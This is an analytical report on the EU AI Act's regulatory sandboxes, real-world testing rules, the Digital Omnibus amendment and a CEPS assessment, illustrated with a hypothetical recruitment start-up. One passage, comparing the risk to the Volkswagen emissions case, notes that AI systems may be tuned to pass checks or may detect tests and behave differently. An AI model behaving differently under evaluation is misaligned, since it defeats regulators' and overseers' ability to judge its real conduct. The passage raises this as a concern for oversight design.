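The AI Act shows how disruptive an unplanned revision can be. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) identifies the postponement of high-risk duties as the amendment's most consequential change. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply. Firms that had prepared on time had already paid for work that their competitors could now put off. If legislators had originally tied the start date to the publication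 of standards, firms would have known what the timing depended on.

Planning reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. A firm that has built a product around a reversible rule cannot recover its investment when regulators reverse the rule. Each review also gives companies another chance to lobby, and large companies can afford to take part in every review. *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* argues that countering regulatory delay matters more to developing markets than getting a rule perfect once. This argument is more persuasive for technical thresholds and guidance than for a firm's basic duties, where frequent changes would cost the most.

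### Who measures the results?

Adaptive rules work well only if the regulator receives good information, and firms usually know more about their products than the regulator does. Renda and colleagues point to two EU measures that ran into this problem and proved very difficult to implement. One required banks to open their payment data to other companies through software interfaces, and the other gave approved researchers access to data from large online platforms.

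CEPS's sharpest warning is about co-regulation, on which the AI Act relies heavily. Except for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, providers mostly assess their own systems, and authorities monitor them afterwards. CEPS fears a repeat of the Volkswagen scandal in a "much more dramatic form". In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

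Renda and colleagues do not spell out the comparison with Volkswagen, but a developer could similarly tune an AI system to pass the checks in a standard even though it performs badly in ordinary use. The system might also behave differently because it detects the test, which some current models can do without being programmed to. Outsiders caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust gases on the road. There is no equally simple way to measure whether a recruitment system treats applicants fairly, and outsiders may not even have access to the system.

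Volkswagen committed fraud, which most developers presumably won't, but a regulator that revises its rules using only firms' own figures could also be misled by honest mistakes or by firms choosing flattering tests. In the prescription example, the ministry avoided this by having independent doctors recheck the renewals. CEPS wants the Commission's guidance to explain how officials can inspect algorithms, with help from the EU's Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville. It says the necessary skills are concentrated in a few people inside the Commission, "if any".

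## The AI Act's regulatory sandboxes and the CEPS assessment

Every EU country must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, either its own or one it shares with other countries. Companies choose whether to apply, and small ones take part for free, apart from any exceptional costs. The main rules are in Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act.

### A recruitment tool in the sandbox

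A ten-person start-up has built a system that ranks job applicants for employers. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so before selling the system, the company must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make sure a person can oversee it. The founders aren't sure what some of these requirements mean for a ranking tool, so they apply to their national sandbox. The authority has three months to answer them.

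The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, timetable, methods and requirements of the test. Their test lasts eight months. The company first runs the system on made-up CVs that differ only in details such as age or sex. Two employers then use it for real vacancies, but their recruiters read every application before they see the ranking. The data protection authority helps supervise the test because the system processes personal data.

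In the third month, the tests show that the system marks people down for gaps in employment, which puts mothers at a disadvantage. The current wording of Article 57, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The company changes the ranking method and repeats the test, and the problem goes away.

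If no effective mitigation had been possible, the authority could have suspended the test, temporarily or permanently, and would have had to inform the AI Office. The Act gives the authority the power to suspend a test but does not expressly require it to do so. Still, it is hard to see how the authority could let a test continue if a significant risk remained and nothing reduced it. Renda and colleagues describe a more direct rule in the Commission's original plan, under which serious risks would have led to immediate correction or suspension.

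At the end of its time in the sandbox, the company can ask for written proof of what it did there, and the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The company may use both documents as evidence that its system complies with the Act. Notified bodies, the outside assessors who examine some products before sale, and the authorities that check products on the market must take the documents "positively into account". But neither document is a certificate, and an authority could still find later that the system breaks the law.

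### What the company gains

The main benefit is advice. The founders learn what their regulator expects while they can still change the product cheaply.

Authorities also cannot fine a company in a sandbox for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the supervising authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law helped to supervise the test and gave guidance.

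Protection from fines under the AI Act is of limited value to a small company. Laboratory testing before sale mostly falls outside the Act, so the protection matters mainly when the employers use the tool on real applicants. Even then, the maximum fine for a small company that breaches high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower, so a start-up with sales of €1 million would risk at most €30,000. Data protection fines can reach €20 million even for a small company, so the data protection authority's participation matters a great deal to the founders.

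Article 59 lets some participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that works on AI risks, summarises the conditions. The project must serve the public interest and need the data, and the company must keep the data secure and in-house and delete it afterwards. Eligible areas include health, energy, transport and public services. A tool for private employers probably doesn't qualify, so the start-up could not rely on Article 59 to train its system on old applications from its customers' files. A similar tool for public job centres would have a better chance.

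The company remains liable for any damage it causes. If the system unfairly keeps an applicant from getting a job during the trial, the applicant can sue as usual.

The founders may also hope to reach the market sooner. The Future of Life Institute points out that the UK's fintech sandbox cut the average authorisation time by 40%. That figure has little relevance to a recruitment company, because the AI Act lets providers of recruitment systems assess their own products, so there is no official approval to speed up. The maker of an AI medical device often has to wait for a notified body and could gain more from a good exit report.

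### Is it still a sandbox?

Renda and colleagues emphasise that the AI Act's impact assessment allowed "no derogations or exemptions from applicable law". Officials could be flexible only where the law already gave them discretion. Such a scheme meets the Commission's definition of a sandbox, which makes exemptions optional, but not the OECD's, which includes a waiver.

The final Act is a little more generous than the 2021 plan because legislators added protection from fines. The underlying duty still applies, so the start-up still has to fix its ranking method. Article 59 comes closest to a real exemption because it permits a use of personal data that might otherwise be unlawful.

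Calling the scheme a sandbox is reasonable, but it mostly tests whether a product complies with the rules. It does little for the kind of firm Renda and Simonelli had in mind in 2019, whose business model conflicts with an old rule. If the founders believed that one of the Act's duties made no sense for ranking tools, they could not run a trial without that duty to show this.

The authority must publish annual reports on its sandbox, which could draw on what companies tell it. These reports include lessons and, where relevant, recommendations for revising the Act, and the Commission must take them into account "where appropriate". Exit reports on individual companies would be more informative, but the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate their enforcement, can read one only if the company agrees. Publishing one also requires the authority's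 agreement. Companies with embarrassing results have a reason to refuse, so the exit reports that the Commission sees may make both the products and the rules look better than they are.

Outside AI, the EU is moving towards a looser idea of a sandbox. On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed common principles for sandboxes in general. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that such sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls the Commission's September proposal for these principles "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". The principles are only a recommendation and give AI authorities no new power to waive the AI Act.

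### Testing without a sandbox

Article 60 of the AI Act allows companies to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, under a plan approved by the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company may generally go ahead, unless national law requires explicit approval. Test subjects must normally give informed consent, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more.

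A sandbox can include the same kind of live testing, in which case the company puts the testing plan into its sandbox plan. A company that tests outside the sandbox gets no protection from fines and no exit report, but it spends less time with officials. A company that already understands its duties and only wants to see how recruiters use the rankings may prefer this, though regulators would probably learn less.

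The Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), opened real-world testing to more companies. Such testing used to cover only the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, but now also covers AI in products under some EU safety laws, including medical devices. Under a new Article 60a, member states may also set up testing schemes for AI in products such as cars and aircraft. These schemes need not require that people can reverse the system's decisions, which is sensible because nobody can undo a car's braking. The wider rules apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

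Easier testing outside a sandbox makes the sandbox less necessary. Companies that enter one will increasingly be those that want the regulator's advice or a document to show customers.

### The CEPS verdict

Renda and colleagues looked for an impact assessment that fully and rigorously applied the innovation principle and found no uncontested example. The AI Act's assessment comes closest, and they call it a "comparatively strong example". The Commission's officials considered whether regulation might push investment abroad, discourage small innovators or delay useful products, and these concerns affected how they compared the options. They chose to concentrate the duties on high-risk uses and leave other systems to voluntary codes of conduct. They rejected a separate voluntary label because it might be too complex and costly, especially for small firms. They also justified sandboxes as a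 way to balance safety and rights with innovation.

CEPS worked on the file it is assessing, as the study discloses in a footnote, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise. The study also contradicts itself on whether the AI Act assessment cites Tool #22. Its count of 219 assessments lists this one as the only one that does, but its case study says the assessment explicitly mentions neither the tool nor the innovation principle. The study's word counts therefore need checking.

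According to the assessment, sandboxes would help regulators spot new dangers early and produce evidence for updating the list of high-risk uses, in addition to the usual promised benefits of legal certainty and speed. CEPS thinks the Commission should have planned better EU-level coordination of sandboxes from the start, along with a central agency to write guidance. The Commission and legislators have since added some of this, including the AI Office and its help desk.

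The Commission's analysis of small firms was weaker. It offered them priority access to sandboxes, lower assessment fees, and help from publicly funded innovation hubs and testing facilities. But it did not estimate how much these measures would save them, how many firms would benefit, or whether the savings would offset the fixed costs of compliance. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board complained about this repeatedly. It also found that the Commission had not convincingly shown that the costs would not disadvantage EU innovators and new entrants.

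A sandbox can only take a few companies at a time. If all 27 member states ran one and each admitted 12 systems a year, they would handle 324 in total. That might be enough, or it might leave out most of the small firms that need help. Without an estimate of demand, nobody can tell whether priority access would benefit many of these firms or only a few.

The Commission also did not plan a way to measure the AI Act's effect on innovation later. Its monitoring indicators cover compliance, risks and the working of the market, but not innovation. CEPS reviewed several later public consultations on the Act's implementation, including one on the draft sandbox rules, and found that they left very little room for questions about innovation.

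CEPS has a mixed view of the Act overall, giving some credit for the extensive guidance, but is more sceptical about sandboxes. It says they have yet to prove their worth on the market, and that the few cases so far, such as Spain's, are "not very reassuring" about their value for testing whether a system conforms to the Act.

### Spain's twelve systems

CEPS gives no figures or reasons for its view of Spain. In another chapter it says that Spain copied its financial sandbox for AI "with limited success so far", again without explaining why.

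The European Parliamentary Research Service is more positive about the same scheme. It describes Spain as apparently the most advanced member state, with a sandbox that opened in 2025 and began hosting 12 high-risk systems. In December 2025 the Spanish AI agency, AESIA, published guidelines on complying with the Act based on this early experience.

Those guidelines are a real result, because AESIA produced them within a year and companies that never entered the sandbox can use them. Supporters of regulatory learning say a sandbox should produce this kind of guidance, although officials might have written something similar after ordinary consultations with firms.

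CEPS's complaint is about conformity testing, where Spain started at a disadvantage because the high-risk duties did not yet apply in 2025. AESIA could tell participants how it interpreted the Act, but it had no finished standards to check their systems against. The protection from fines also gave companies little benefit, since they could not yet breach the high-risk duties. A weak result under these conditions would be poor evidence of how a sandbox would perform in 2028.

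Neither CEPS nor the parliamentary researchers report how many of the 12 systems completed the programme, what their makers changed, how long it took or how many systems reached the market, all of which a proper evaluation would include. "Unproven" would therefore be fairer than "not very reassuring". *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) similarly calls it an "open and contested question" whether AI sandboxes in general can deliver both innovation and safety.

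### Can the authorities cope?

Most countries were far behind Spain. The European Parliamentary Research Service cites an August 2025 count by Ahern, in which one country had a working sandbox, five were setting one up, four had said they intended to and 16 had not communicated any plans. (These add up to 26, although the EU has 27 members.) The Future of Life Institute had already described Denmark's sandbox as operational in May 2025, so one or two countries had a working sandbox in August, depending on what counts as an AI sandbox. Some of the 16 have probably started work since. The Act requires the AI Office to keep a public list of planned and existing sandboxes.

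The Digital Omnibus postponed the original deadline of 2 August 2026 by a year. More time helps authorities recruit staff, but they also have to agree on how to test AI systems. *The Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) warns that assessment methods are fragmented and proposes a common framework to support technical assessment. In the recruitment example, officials would have to decide how large a difference between men's and women's rankings is acceptable, and which statistical test to use. Two competent authorities could easily give different answers.

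The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that companies might exploit such differences by choosing the least strict sandbox. Ahern would keep the national sandboxes rather than replace them with a central one, but argues that the EU should lead on coordination so that innovators get consistent messages about basic compliance questions. Such coordination is close to what CEPS says was missing in 2021.

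The Commission's main instrument for this is an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that all the sandboxes must follow. It published a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), in December 2025. The rules were still a draft in March 2026, when the European Data Protection Supervisor formally commented on them (EDPS, 2026). In July the Digital Omnibus required the rules to also cover how sandboxes are governed, including the role of data protection authorities and cooperation between countries. Authorities that began early had to design their sandboxes without final rules and may have to redesign them.

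The Digital Omnibus also allows the AI Office to run a sandbox at EU level. When the amendment was still a proposal, the law firm CMS reported that this sandbox would operate from 2028. The final text gives no date and says only that the AI Office "may" establish it.

Small firms get priority access to the EU-level sandbox, but few of them are likely to qualify. It covers AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or another company in its group, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The start-up with the recruitment tool could enter only if it had built its own general-purpose model. A company of ten people would probably use a model from OpenAI or Google instead, and would then have to use a national sandbox. The EU-level sandbox may help the AI Office supervise large developers, but it will do little to correct differences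 between national authorities.

### Will companies apply?

Even a well-run sandbox may struggle to attract applicants, because companies that enter have to show officials the weaknesses of an unfinished product, and those officials keep their normal powers to investigate and order corrections. Large companies have lawyers who can interpret the Act without revealing those weaknesses to officials, while small companies need the advice more but have less time for the paperwork.

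Companies can also get help more cheaply than through a sandbox. The Act requires the Commission to set up a single online interface where they can ask for non-binding guidance on whether a product complies. The EU and its member states are also spending more than €220 million over five years on testing facilities for AI in farming, healthcare, manufacturing and cities, according to the Future of Life Institute. A recruitment tool doesn't fit well into any of these sectors, so the start-up would still have some reason to apply to a sandbox.

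A company developing a recruitment system would need to apply to a sandbox early. The high-risk duties for these systems begin on 2 December 2027, four months after the deadline for national sandboxes. If the company's country opened a sandbox on the last permitted day and admitted it at once, an eight-month test would run until April 2028. By then, competitors would already have had to comply without the sandbox's advice. The Digital Omnibus has improved matters slightly, because under the original timetable the sandboxes and the duties were due on the same day. Countries that want their sandboxes to help companies prepare for the Act will have to open them well before the new deadline.
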